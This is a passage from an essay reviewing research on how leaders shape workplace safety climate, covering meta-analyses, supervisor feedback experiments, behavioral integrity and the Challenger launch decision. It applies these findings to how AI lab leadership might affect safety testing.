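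Across three samples with 948 people, Li and colleagues found that destructive leadership correlated positively with safety compliance (0.54) but negatively with safety participation (−0.39). Studies of abusive bosses showed the same pattern. If these results hold up in larger samples, frightened employees follow the rules more carefully but volunteer less. In an AI lab run this way, employees could complete every safety form on time but never report a flaw that the forms don't cover.

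### Why reviews disagree about passive leadership

The Calgary review linked passive leadership to worse climate, less knowledge, weaker motivation, less safe behavior and more injuries. A smaller meta-analysis, also from 2022, linked it to worse climate too but found no clear effect on participation (an estimate of 0.13, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.29, based on eight samples with 2,400 people). Li and colleagues reported −0.30 for what they called passive leadership and almost exactly zero for laissez-faire leadership, in which the leader avoids leading altogether.

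Part of the problem is that "passive" covers different kinds of boss. One never mentions safety, and another ignores it until somebody makes a mistake and then punishes them severely. Employees of the second boss may attend safety meetings out of fear, which could offset the harm when results for both kinds are averaged. Some reviewers put both in one category, and others separate them.

The samples are also too small and too varied to show that passive leadership is harmless. The −0.30 in Li and colleagues' review comes from a single study of 169 people. Their laissez-faire leadership result has a margin of error from −0.37 to 0.36, so it is compatible with serious harm, no effect or some benefit. The Calgary team's conclusion is safer because it draws on more evidence and several outcomes.

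### Do good leaders prevent accidents, or do accidents spoil leaders' ratings?

An accident can change how employees judge safety at their workplace. If a colleague loses a finger in a machine that management had promised to repair, the next survey will probably show a worse safety climate. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) pointed out that many studies had counted injuries from before the survey and treated them as results of the climate. The review separated these studies from those that counted injuries after the survey.

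Past injuries correlated at −0.29 with a group's safety climate, and climate correlated at −0.24 with later injuries. The margins of error overlap widely, so the data don't show that either direction is stronger. Climate does predict later injuries to some degree, but part of the usual correlation may come from injuries affecting climate. For individual employees' views of climate, Beus and colleagues found 32 samples that measured past injuries and only one study that measured later ones.

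Of the topics that safety climate surveys cover, employees' view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably, which supports the idea that leaders matter. But the surveys predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. Climate can change after a merger or a change of boss, so a survey from two years ago may be out of date.

Relying on a single questionnaire creates a different problem, since a good mood can raise every score on it. Christian and colleagues compared individual views of climate with behavior and accidents, but 92% of the safety measures in the studies they used for this came from the employees themselves. Lyubykh and colleagues found signs that this practice had affected results across the field and that studies with weak or no effects were missing from the literature. Li and colleagues included only self-reports so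 that they could compare like with like, but this left them no way to check whether self-reporting had biased their results.

Christian and colleagues checked whether measuring climate and accidents with the same questionnaire inflated the link between them. Group climate had a correlation of −0.42 with accidents in medical and government records, but only −0.21 with accidents that employees reported themselves. If shared questionnaires were inflating the results, the correlation with self-reported accidents should have been the stronger one. The difference could still be due to chance, and the check did not cover leadership.

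Official records can also misrepresent a leader's effect on safety because many injuries go unrecorded. Beus and colleagues cite a U.S. government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries are never reported, partly because employees fear punishment or losing a bonus. A manager who punishes bad news may therefore have a better record than one who welcomes it. When a new leader persuades people to speak up, recorded injuries can rise even as the workplace becomes safer.

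### What happens when researchers coach supervisors?

A field experiment avoids most of these problems. Researchers change how some supervisors behave, leave others alone and compare their teams afterward. Few researchers have run one, but four experiments stand out.

In 2002 the organizational psychologist Dov Zohar published an experiment in which researchers repeatedly asked workers about their latest conversations with their supervisor. Each week the supervisors in the experimental groups learned how often they had talked about safety. Their own managers received the same figures and used them to make clear that safety had priority over speed and schedules. Supervisors in the control groups got no feedback, and their conversations did not change. In the experimental groups, supervisors talked about safety more, minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs and safety climate scores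 rose.

In a 42-week study published in 2010, Pete Kines and colleagues tried something similar with five construction gangs. They coached the foremen of two gangs and gave them feedback every two weeks, while the other three gangs served as controls. At the start, workers said safety came up in only 6% to 16% of their exchanges with the foreman. Observers also checked the sites for hazards such as missing railings and blocked walkways. The share of items in safe condition rose by 7% in one coached gang and 12% in the other, with no significant change in the control gangs. But survey scores for safety climate improved in only one of the coached gangs, and only on one of seven dimensions.

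In a 2009 study, Jane Mullen and Kevin Kelloway tested classroom training instead of feedback. They randomly assigned leaders from 21 health care organizations to a course in general transformational leadership, a course that applied it to safety, or no course. The safety course improved leaders' attitudes to safety and employees' ratings of their safety leadership. This evidence is weaker than Zohar's or Kines's because it comes mostly from questionnaires, and leaders who have just taken a course know which answers are expected.

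The most careful of the four studies is a 2014 randomized experiment by Zohar and Tal Polachek. Over twelve weeks, each supervisor in the experimental group had two individual feedback sessions, based on what seven to nine of their workers remembered about their latest conversation with the supervisor. The sessions covered whether the supervisor had talked about safety and productivity together or had neglected one for the other. Climate, teamwork, workers' reports of their own safe behavior and scores from a separate safety audit all improved. In the control group, only self-reported safe behavior changed, so the audit scores are more convincing than the workers' reports.

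These experiments come closest to testing Schein's claim that employees learn from what leaders regularly pay attention to. The researchers didn't give supervisors new equipment or rewrite the rules. In three of the four experiments, they mainly changed what supervisors talked about, and a measure other than an opinion survey improved (earplug use, railings or audit scores). This is good evidence that the conduct of immediate supervisors can make work safer.

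The experiments were small and mostly lasted less than a year, and Zohar helped run two of them. None was large enough to show an effect on fatal accidents. Supervisors who know that researchers are asking about their conversations may also behave better until the researchers leave. The experiments cover only part of what people mean by leadership, and none tested the chief executive of a large company, whose influence may work differently.

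### What carries over to an AI lab?

The best-supported lesson for AI labs is that managers' everyday conversations with their teams matter for safety. Lab researchers have fewer fixed safety rules than construction workers, and much of what protects the public is participation, such as reporting an odd test result or asking for another week. Leaders seem to influence participation at least as much as they influence rule-following, although most of the evidence comes from questionnaires.

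It is unclear whether office staff respond to leaders as strongly as factory workers do. Li and colleagues found a stronger link between leadership and safe behavior in low-risk workplaces, including finance, education and information technology, than in mines and on building sites (0.30 against 0.18). The smaller 2022 meta-analysis found the reverse, with 0.08 in low-risk industries and 0.47 in high-risk ones, but it counted the army as low-risk. Neither comparison fits an AI lab well. Safe behavior in an office study means things like adjusting a chair or joining a fire drill, which protect the employee, whereas a tester who delays a model's release protects strangers and may annoy colleagues.

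The link between leadership and injuries applies least to AI labs. A leader may reduce everyday accidents without reducing the risk of a disaster, as at BP's refineries. No experiment on AI labs could directly measure leadership's effect on disasters. For example, each of the five main labs might have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and better leadership might halve it. The expected number of catastrophes over ten years would then fall from 0.5 to 0.25, which is too small a difference to detect from the record.

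Reverse causation is also a greater problem at an AI lab than in a factory. If injuries lower safety climate scores, a long period without injuries should raise them. Staff at a lab that has never had a catastrophe may therefore rate their leaders as cautious when the lab has only been lucky. In a factory with bad habits, frequent small injuries correct that impression. Staff at a lab would need to hear about near misses, and leaders have much control over whether they do.

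A lab could run Zohar and Polachek's experiment on its own managers. It could randomly choose half of the team leads, ask their staff each week whether their latest conversation with their lead was about safety, speed or both, and show those leads the answers. After three months, people from outside the teams could count the required tests finished before each launch and the concerns staff had raised in writing. A rise in written concerns would be hard to interpret on its own, since it could mean more candor or more problems. The count of finished tests would be easier to interpret, provided nobody had quietly shortened the list of required tests.

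## Do executives or direct supervisors matter more?

The coaching experiments changed how immediate supervisors behaved, but these supervisors don't buy the machines or set the production schedule. Dov Zohar's multilevel model of safety climate covers both executives and direct supervisors. Executives set policy, such as requiring workers to switch off a machine before cleaning it, and supervisors turn the policy into instructions for a particular shift. Workers judge the two levels separately, so they can believe that the company cares about safety but their own boss doesn't, or the reverse. In this model, organizational climate is employees' shared view of top management's commitment to safety, and group climate is a team's shared view of its direct supervisor's commitment.

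The two climates can differ because supervisors have discretion. Procedures can't cover every situation, and safety often competes with speed. A supervisor who is behind schedule may tell workers to clean a machine while it is running. Workers may not read much into one such order, but if the supervisor relaxes the rules whenever work is late, they will conclude that speed comes first, regardless of the official policy.

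Zohar expected supervisors to influence behavior more than executives do, because supervisors respond to it frequently and immediately. A supervisor can praise or criticize a worker several times a day, while a raise after an annual review is distant and uncertain. People tend to give too much weight to consequences that are recent or close.

### A test in 36 factories

*A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) tested its model on 3,952 production workers in 401 groups at 36 small and medium-sized factories. The workers filled out two 27-item questionnaires. One covered top management, including whether it was strict about safety when work fell behind schedule, and the other covered similar points about the direct supervisor. Zohar and Luria used 16 items from each to score safety climate.

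Over the next three months, observers visited each group seven times at random moments and recorded what share of the workers' behavior was safe, which averaged 66%. A senior inspector also rated how well each factory controlled hazards such as noise, fire and toxic substances. Neither measure relied on workers' self-reports, which makes this study stronger than most research on leadership styles. The table shows how each climate correlated with each measure.

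| | Safe behavior in the group | Control of hazards in the factory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organizational climate | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Group climate | 0.38 | 0.20 |

Organizational climate was more closely linked to hazards, while group climate was more closely linked to behavior. This makes sense, since top managers pay for ventilation and fire doors, while supervisors see whether workers are wearing goggles.

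Zohar and Luria then tested whether executives affect workers' behavior only through supervisors. Organizational climate predicted safe behavior, after adjusting for how dangerous each factory's work was. When they added group climate to the model, it had a strong effect, and the effect of organizational climate was no longer distinguishable from zero. They concluded that organizational climate affects behavior entirely through group climate.

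"The whole effect" is probably too strong. The two climates correlated at 0.41, and organizational climate correlated with behavior at 0.20. A rough calculation from the published correlations, without the adjustment for danger, attributes 0.15 of that 0.20, about three quarters, to the path through group climate. With only 36 factories, the study could easily have missed the remaining 0.05. The same workers also rated both levels at the same time, so a good supervisor may have improved their opinion of top management.

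### How much room do supervisors have?

Detailed procedures should leave supervisors less room to set their own priorities. Zohar and Luria asked workers how standardized their jobs were, for example whether there was only one way to do the work. Group climate followed organizational climate more closely where work was more routine and procedures were more detailed. The effect was small, and including it in the model raised the share of differences in group climate explained from 22% to 25%.

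Groups within a factory also differed less when procedures were detailed (a correlation of −0.24) and when workers agreed about top management's priorities (−0.19). They differed least when both were true. With 36 factories, either correlation alone could be due to chance. Consistency isn't always good for safety, since a company with strict procedures and an obvious preference for speed could have uniformly careless teams.

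Supervisors can use their discretion to make work safer. Of the work groups whose safety climate differed sharply from their factory's, 84% had a better climate than the factory. Zohar and Luria suggested that top managers tolerate a supervisor who is stricter than company policy, at least while the added expense is small. The 84% figure is puzzling, though, because workers on average scored their supervisors lower than top management (3.37 against 3.69 out of 5). The two questionnaires had different items, so the figure may depend on how the researchers put the scores on a common scale.

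*Group Leaders as Gatekeepers* (Zohar and Luria, 2010) found that when an organization's safety climate was poor, transformational supervisors kept their own group's climate better. Other supervisors may depend more on their own bosses. Zohar (2002) found that the safety climate of teams under transactional or passive supervisors varied widely with how much priority the supervisor's own manager gave to safety. Middle managers therefore matter too, even though most workers seldom deal with them.

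### One rule, two team leads

Suppose an AI lab requires its teams to finish all safety tests before a release, unless the team lead judges that the result is already clear. Three days before the launch, two testing teams each have half of their tests left. The first lead tells the head of research that the team needs ten more days. The second lead sees nothing alarming in the results so far and declares them clear, which the rule also allows.

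Both teams would probably give similar answers about the lab's executives, who wrote the rule and set the deadline, but they would give different answers about their leads. The first team has learned that it must finish a test even when the test is late, while the second has learned that an unclear result will be treated as clear once time runs out. A month later, a tester on the second team who notices something odd at six in the evening has good reason to go home without investigating it.

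The executives could narrow the gap between the teams by requiring someone outside the team to approve any exception. They could also make things worse. If the chief executive congratulates the second team at an all-staff meeting for being on time, the first team also learns that the company rewards being on time. The first team's lead can still insist on complete tests, but will have to explain why the team should ignore that message.

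### From chief executives to injuries

Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr (2016), in *Safety in the C-Suite*, studied how chief executives' influence passes down through 54 organizations in Saskatchewan, Canada. They asked 229 top managers to rate their chief executive's commitment to safety, 1,398 supervisors to rate top management's, and 2,714 front-line employees to rate their supervisors and report their own injuries.

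Where top managers saw a chief executive committed to safety, supervisors saw more commitment from top management, and employees got more support for safety from their supervisors. Employees with supportive supervisors reported fewer injuries. In HR Reporter's *Safety, from the top*, Tucker said the most important lesson was how much chief executives' conversations with their senior team matter.

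Because different people rated each level, one person's good mood could not raise every score. The evidence linking supervisors to injuries is weaker, since employees rated their supervisors and reported injuries on the same survey, and an injured worker may blame the boss. The organizations had between 15 and 3,085 employees, according to Tucker and Germain (2017), in *New Research*. At the smallest, the chief executive may know every worker by name.

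The chain doesn't show which level matters most. *Leading to Safety* (Tucker, 2016) reports simpler correlations from the wider project that included these organizations. Across up to 65 organizations, injuries that caused missed work correlated at −0.33 with the chief executive's commitment, −0.54 with top management's and −0.47 with supervisors'. The chief executive's correlation may be weaker because top managers rated the chief executive, while the other two scores came from the same employees who reported the injuries. In a follow-up of 31 organizations a year later, the chief executive's correlation was slightly stronger than the other two (−0.35, compared with −0.33 for top management and −0.24 for supervisors), but differences this small mean little in such a small sample. Most of the organizations had also signed a public safety charter, so the project probably included few chief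 executives who didn't care about safety.

Tucker found that when top managers' performance reviews covered safety, supervisors saw strong commitment from top management even if the chief executive scored low on ethical leadership. This supports Hopkins's view that structure matters, because a routine review partly made up for the chief executive's shortcomings.

### When executives reach workers directly

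Later studies suggest that in some jobs, supervisors pass on less of the executives' influence than they did in Zohar and Luria's factories. Truck drivers, for example, spend most of their time alone. *Individual employee's perceptions of "Group-level Safety Climate" (supervisor referenced)* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 8,095 drivers at eight American companies and found that their views of top management and of their supervisor predicted safe driving equally well. But the two views correlated at 0.78, so they were hard to separate.

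Gao, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Multilevel Safety Climate and Safety Performance in the Construction Industry*, surveyed 1,030 workers on six building sites in Vietnam. Top management's commitment had a total effect of 0.42 on safe behavior, of which only 0.09 went through supervisors. The remaining 0.33 includes any influence that reached workers through their colleagues, which a separate analysis found to be considerable. It may also be inflated, because the workers rated their own behavior on the same questionnaire.

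Researchers also disagree about whether a good supervisor can make up for bad executives. Among the truck drivers, each level mattered more when the other scored low, suggesting that one could replace the other. *Role of Supervisor Behavioral Integrity for Safety* (Peker, Doğru and Meşe, 2022) found something closer to the opposite among 389 workers at a Turkish appliance factory. Top management's commitment was more strongly linked to safe behavior, through workers' motivation, when workers thought their supervisor's words about safety matched the supervisor's actions. Both results could be true, because a careful supervisor may protect a team from indifferent executives, while an insincere one may make good executives hard to believe.

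Supervisors can also influence the managers above them. Larsman, Ulfdotter Samuelsson and colleagues (2024), in *Role modeling of safety-leadership behaviors in the construction industry*, surveyed 51 Swedish construction supervisors twice, about four months apart. Supervisors whose site managers praised safe work gave more such praise themselves four months later, and supervisors who gave more praise at the start later saw more of it from their managers. The sample was small, and the supervisors rated both themselves and their managers.

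### Research leads and executives at AI labs

Nobody seems to have published a multilevel climate study of an AI lab, so applying the model to one involves some guesswork. The closest equivalent of a factory supervisor is a research lead, who decides whether an odd result deserves another day of work and whether a test is good enough. Research is much less routine than factory work, and few written procedures cover these choices. If Zohar and Luria are right about discretion, climate should vary more between a lab's teams than between groups on a production line. Readers of a survey that reported only the lab's average could then miss a careless team.

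A few executives, however, decide when to release a model and how to divide the compute. These decisions resemble the factories' spending on ventilation and fire doors, which was more closely related to organizational climate than to group climate. A research lead can persuade a team to report every flaw it finds, but cannot stop the chief executive from releasing the model anyway. The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team cared about its work, but by most accounts they could not get the team the compute it wanted.

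Executives therefore have more influence over whether a dangerous model is released, and research leads have more influence over whether anyone discovers that it is dangerous. Each depends on the other. For example, a cautious chief executive may read that a test found no problems without knowing that the team stopped halfway.

Lab executives may also influence staff more directly than factory executives do. Mark Chen, for example, told OpenAI's staff himself why the safety teams were moving into research. An engineer who hears from an executive doesn't have to rely on a research lead to learn what the company wants. In this respect, AI lab staff may be more like the truck drivers than the factory workers, although an engineer usually needs a team to finish a test, whereas a driver can follow the speed limit alone.

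A lab with 40 teams, for example, could study its research leads fairly easily by asking staff separately about their lead and about the executives, then checking which teams finished their required tests. It couldn't measure the executives' effect this way, because all 40 teams have the same executives. Comparing the five main labs wouldn't help much either, because with only five companies, a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test. No climate study described so far has found a link between leadership and safety anywhere near that strong.

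A better approach would be to survey the same teams before and after a change of executive. OpenAI could have done this in July 2026, when Mia Glaese took charge of its safety teams. But the teams' place in the company changed at the same time, so it would have been hard to separate the two effects.

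## What happens when leaders' words and deeds differ?

In the Turkish appliance factory, top management's commitment to safety mattered more when workers thought their supervisor's actions matched the supervisor's words. Simons (2002), in *Behavioral Integrity*, gave the name "behavioral integrity" to the pattern of alignment employees see between a manager's words and deeds, especially whether the manager keeps promises and acts on professed values.

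Behavioral integrity differs from honesty because it depends on whether employees see a manager's words and deeds as matching. If a head of research sincerely promises the testers more chips and the chief executive then gives the chips to the product team, the promise was honest, but the testers still saw a manager say one thing and do another. A lie that nobody discovers doesn't harm a manager's behavioral integrity. The dispute over whether Sam Altman was candid with OpenAI's board is mainly about honesty.

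Behavioral integrity also doesn't require good values. A chief executive who tells everyone that speed comes first, and then releases a model with half the tests unfinished, would score high. Halbesleben, Leroy and colleagues (2013), in *Living Up to Safety Values in Health Care*, acknowledged that a leader could show integrity in disregarding safety. They therefore measured behavioral integrity for safety, a narrower concept that means living up to high safety values the leader has professed.

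### Trust and clarity

Simons, Leroy and colleagues (2015), in *How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers*, combined 35 samples. Leaders' behavioral integrity, or how well their words and deeds match, correlated at 0.78 with employees' trust in them, 0.56 with commitment to the organization, 0.27 with how well employees did their assigned work, and 0.26 with voluntary help beyond it. The correlation with trust is less impressive than it looks, because trusting a boss partly means expecting the boss to keep promises. The correlation with assigned work likely ranges from 0.02 to 0.53 depending on the workplace.

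The researchers had expected trust to depend more on moral integrity, meaning consistent adherence to values that employees find acceptable, than on behavioral integrity. But an earlier meta-analysis had put the correlation between trust and moral integrity at 0.67, lower than their own figure for behavioral integrity. Employees may care more about being able to predict their boss than about sharing the boss's values, although the two figures come from different sets of studies.

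Trust and commitment explained only part of the link between leaders' consistency and performance. In Simons and colleagues' path model, the route through both had a strength of 0.72 × 0.55 × 0.23, or about 0.09, while the remaining direct link was 0.27. They suggested that the rest comes from clarity, since employees waste less effort guessing what their boss wants when the boss means what they say. The model didn't include a measure of clarity, so this is still a guess. The meta-analysis also didn't cover safety.

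### Following rules and admitting mistakes

Strict enforcement of safety rules can discourage people from reporting mistakes, because a mistake often involves a broken rule. For example, a nurse who gave the wrong dose after skipping a check would have to admit both. Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*, called this a double bind and studied whether head nurses could ease it.

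Researchers surveyed 54 teams, each with a head nurse and at least three other nurses, at four Belgian hospitals (The Oncology Nurse, *Staff Medical Errors Impacted by Leadership's Commitment to Safety*). The nurses put anonymous questionnaires in a sealed box or envelope, and the researchers examined reported errors six months later (*Nurses speak up when they feel safe, study says*).

Teams whose head nurses' actions matched what they said about safety gave safety a higher priority. They also had more psychological safety: members felt able to speak up without being punished. Teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer treatment errors, while teams with more psychological safety reported more of them.

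These results are compatible because reported errors, like recorded injuries, can rise even as the actual number falls. Suppose a team makes 20 errors a month and reports half of them, or 10. If better leadership cuts the errors to 15 and raises the share reported to 80%, the team will report 12. But Leroy and colleagues counted only reported errors, so they couldn't show that the actual number fell.

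Halbesleben and colleagues surveyed 658 nurses at four hospitals in the American Midwest three times, six months apart. They asked the nurses about all their own injuries, such as needlesticks, and which ones they had reported. The nurses also rated their head nurse on statements such as "Regarding safety, my head nurse delivers the consequences he or she describes."

Nurses who gave higher ratings in the first survey had fewer injuries over the next six months (a correlation of −0.38) and missed less work because of them (−0.29). They also reported a larger share of their injuries (0.19). They took fewer shortcuts around safety procedures and felt freer to speak to their head nurse. In the researchers' model, these two differences explained the link between ratings and injuries.

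It is less clear whether the ratings or the injuries came first. Over the first six months, ratings predicted later injuries better than injuries predicted later ratings (−0.38 against −0.15), but over the next six months the two were about equal (−0.17 against −0.20). The researchers rejected reverse causation because adding links from injuries to later ratings made their model fit much worse. Extra links don't normally worsen a model's fit, so that result is hard to interpret. The nurses also rated only about 50 head nurses in total, and the researchers didn't know which nurses had the same head nurse, so the results may look more certain than they are.

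When leaders keep their word, staff could plausibly become more likely both to follow safety rules and to report breaking them. Suppose a team lead at an AI lab promises that no model will be released until its tests are finished, and that nobody will be punished for admitting to a skipped test. A tester who has skipped one will watch what happens to a colleague who admits to doing the same. If the lead extends the deadline so the test can be run and leaves the colleague's bonus alone, the tester learns that the lead is serious about the rule and that it is safe to confess. If the lead punishes the colleague, the next person to skip a test will probably hide it, and the team will appear from its records to be following the rule perfectly.

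### Advertised values and perceived integrity

Almost any company can claim to have integrity. In *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) read the websites of the large American companies in the S&P 500 and found that 70% advertised integrity or a related value. Those companies had more satisfied customers but were no more profitable and faced no fewer class-action lawsuits.

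Employees' opinions were more informative. The researchers used employee surveys from 679 companies that had applied for a list of the best employers. Employees scored their company on statements including "Management's actions match its words". Among the publicly traded companies, a score one standard deviation higher on this statement was associated with a 0.19 standard deviation higher Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets.

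However, contented employees may praise everything about their company. Their answers to the statement about words and actions correlated at 0.91 with their answers on whether management was honest and ethical, so Simons's distinction between the two is hard to see in practice. To remove this general goodwill, Guiso and colleagues adjusted for answers to a supposedly unrelated statement, "This is a physically safe place to work". When they used "I can be myself around here" instead, the link with Tobin's q rose from 0.19 to 0.47. If managers' integrity does make work safer, as the nursing studies suggest, adjusting for safety may have removed some of the real effect.

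Publicly traded companies scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones. Guiso and colleagues suggested that this is because the chief executive of a public company has to address employees and investors at the same time. If a manager breaks a rule, for example, a harsh public punishment would warn the staff but might make investors suspect wider trouble, so the chief executive may soften it. The data don't show that going public causes the lower scores. Of the two companies surveyed both before and after they went public, one scored much lower afterward and the other slightly higher.

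*When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (Sull, Turconi and Sull, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2020) compared the official values of 444 large organizations with how employees described them in anonymous Glassdoor reviews. It gave a value more weight if the company listed few others. For all nine values studied, the correlation between official emphasis and employees' opinions was very weak, and for four it was negative. Boeing had listed safety among its "enduring values" before its scandal.

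People who post reviews may not be typical employees, and some companies may advertise a value because they know they lack it. Even so, an official list of values seems nearly useless as a guide to behavior. An AI lab's safety framework should be more useful because it names tests and safeguards, so employees can check whether leaders did what they promised.

### Hypocrisy or a change of mind?

Employees can notice a mismatch between a leader's words and deeds without condemning it. *From Inconsistency to Hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) argues that people call a mismatch hypocrisy when they think someone is claiming a moral benefit they haven't earned, such as trust or the right to judge others. As head of the restaurant chain Panera Bread, Ron Shaich championed workers' rights and then replaced many cashiers with computers. A critic might say Shaich wanted credit for supporting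 workers without paying to employ them, while a sympathetic observer might think the company couldn't afford to keep all the cashiers.

In experiments that Effron and colleagues reviewed, participants read about a student who promoted safe sex on campus radio but failed to practice it. They judged the student less harshly when the lapse came before the broadcast, because the student seemed to have learned from it. People were also more forgiving of those who had suffered for their past behavior or who openly admitted the inconsistency. A politician who switched sides on gay marriage seemed more hypocritical if the original position had rested on moral rather than practical grounds, even to participants who liked the new position.

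An AI lab that drops a safety commitment is at a disadvantage because the promise came first and the lab may have given moral reasons for it. But most of these experiments used short stories about strangers, so employees who have known a leader for years may be either more forgiving or less forgiving than the participants were. Observers' loyalties also affect their judgment. Political opponents were more likely than supporters to see a politician's inconsistency as hypocrisy, so an accusation of hypocrisy is weak evidence by itself.

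### Four tests of a change of position

The research suggests four things that supporters and critics can check when a leader abandons a safety commitment. The table applies them to the Thursday case, assuming the chief executive had promised never to release a model before its tests were finished.

| Test | Passes | Fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice given in advance | The chief executive announces on Monday that the rule will change | Staff find out on Friday, after the release |
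| Reasons stated | The announcement names the tests that no longer seem useful and explains why | The announcement repeats that the lab takes safety seriously |
| Costs borne | The lab delays another product to pay for different safeguards | The lab gains sales and gives up nothing |
| Same account to every audience | Staff, investors and regulators hear the same explanation | Investors hear that the rule was hurting sales, and staff hear that the tests didn't work |

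By announcing a change in advance, a leader shows that they aren't trying to keep the credit for a rule the lab no longer follows. If the leader also gives reasons, others can check whether the leader has learned something, and employees can understand the new rule. If the lab loses something by making the change, the change is less likely to be just a way to make money. The last test addresses the problem that leaders speak to employees and investors at the same time.

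Nobody seems to have tried these tests together on real decisions, and each has exceptions. A lab may have no time to give notice during a cyberattack, and it can withhold security details from the public as long as what it does disclose is consistent. The cost test is the weakest, because a lab shouldn't have to sacrifice anything to drop a useless rule. The tests also measure candor rather than judgment, so a leader could pass all four and still release a dangerous model.

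### Can talking about safety discourage candor?

A leader who talks a lot about safety has more to lose by admitting a shortcut. In one experiment that Effron and colleagues describe, students imagined a thesis advisor who either claimed to have their interests at heart or openly put her own first. Students saw the advisor who claimed to care as having less behavioral integrity if she failed to help them, but helping made little difference to how they saw the openly selfish one. Some companies have concealed environmental certifications they had earned, because publicizing them would have drawn attention to the damage they did elsewhere. An AI lab's leaders could similarly decide to say less about safety, or to hide the times they fall short.

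But strong words can also protect a leader. In another experiment, participants read about an executive who promoted five white employees and passed over two Black ones. When his motive was unclear, participants judged him less harshly if he had a history of championing racial equality, but when he was openly racist, the same history made him seem more hypocritical. Skipping a safety test is often ambiguous, since people can disagree about whether the test was needed. A lab leader known for caring about safety may therefore get too much benefit of the doubt.

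Effron and colleagues advise leaders to keep stating their values but to explain in advance why those values may be hard to live up to. This would help an honest leader, but a cynical one could add so many qualifications that no decision would break a promise. Behavioral integrity alone is therefore a poor way to compare labs. If one lab promises ten tests before each release and runs eight, while another promises two and runs both, the first has tested its model more thoroughly despite breaking its promise.

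## Why did NASA's managers not act on their engineers' warnings?

Before every space shuttle launch, NASA required each contractor to certify in writing that its part of the vehicle was ready to fly. Both Challenger and Columbia passed these reviews, but Challenger was destroyed in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, killing all seven crew members on each. In each case, engineers had seen the danger and told a manager. A presidential commission led by William Rogers investigated the first accident and an independent board investigated the second, and both blamed NASA's management as well as its hardware.

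### A rubber seal in the cold

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint to keep burning gas from escaping. When the rocket ignited, the pressure bent the joint open slightly, and the rings had to spring outward within a fraction of a second to keep the gap closed. Cold rubber springs back slowly. In 1985 Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

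The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces the problem to a 1977 test in which a joint opened under pressure instead of closing. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. Gas damaged one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, but the shuttle returned safely, and over the next few years NASA and Thiokol kept raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In December 1982 NASA listed the joint as a part that could destroy the shuttle if it failed, because the second ring was not a reliable backup. Three months later it waived its requirement for a backup. In July 1985, after gas had burned past one ring and damaged the next, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, put a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

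The damage that prompted Mulloy's constraint had occurred in a joint at the rocket's nozzle. On July 31, 1985, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, warned in a memo to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that failure would kill the crew. He asked for a dedicated team. Lund announced one three weeks later, but in October another engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that the rest of the company kept delaying the team's work. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, but he told the commission that he had not voiced this concern "to the right people."

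### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at Kennedy Space Center in Florida for Challenger's launch the next morning. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and gas had left a thick band of black soot behind one of them. The forecast alarmed Thiokol's engineers in Utah, and Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at Kennedy, asked for a teleconference with NASA. The main session began at 8:45 p.m.

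The engineers went through their charts, and Lund concluded that NASA should not launch with O-rings colder than 53°F. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, for a recommendation. Kilminster backed the engineers, so the contractor's official advice at that point was to wait.

NASA's managers challenged the advice. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the damage. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but he had no figures to prove cold was the cause. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation but said NASA would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and later accepted that he might have asked whether NASA should wait until April.

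Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line, but Thiokol's private caucus lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, but both stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then decided to recommend launching. Boisjoly could not recall any engineer supporting the launch.

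At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out the new recommendation. He said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that if the first ring failed, the second should seal. Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald, who was in the room with Mulloy and Reinartz, kept arguing after the call and told them he wouldn't want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning. A joint in the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight.

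Boisjoly's side had better evidence than it realized. That night both sides compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had occurred at a wide range of temperatures. The pattern became obvious when the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300.

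### Who had to prove what

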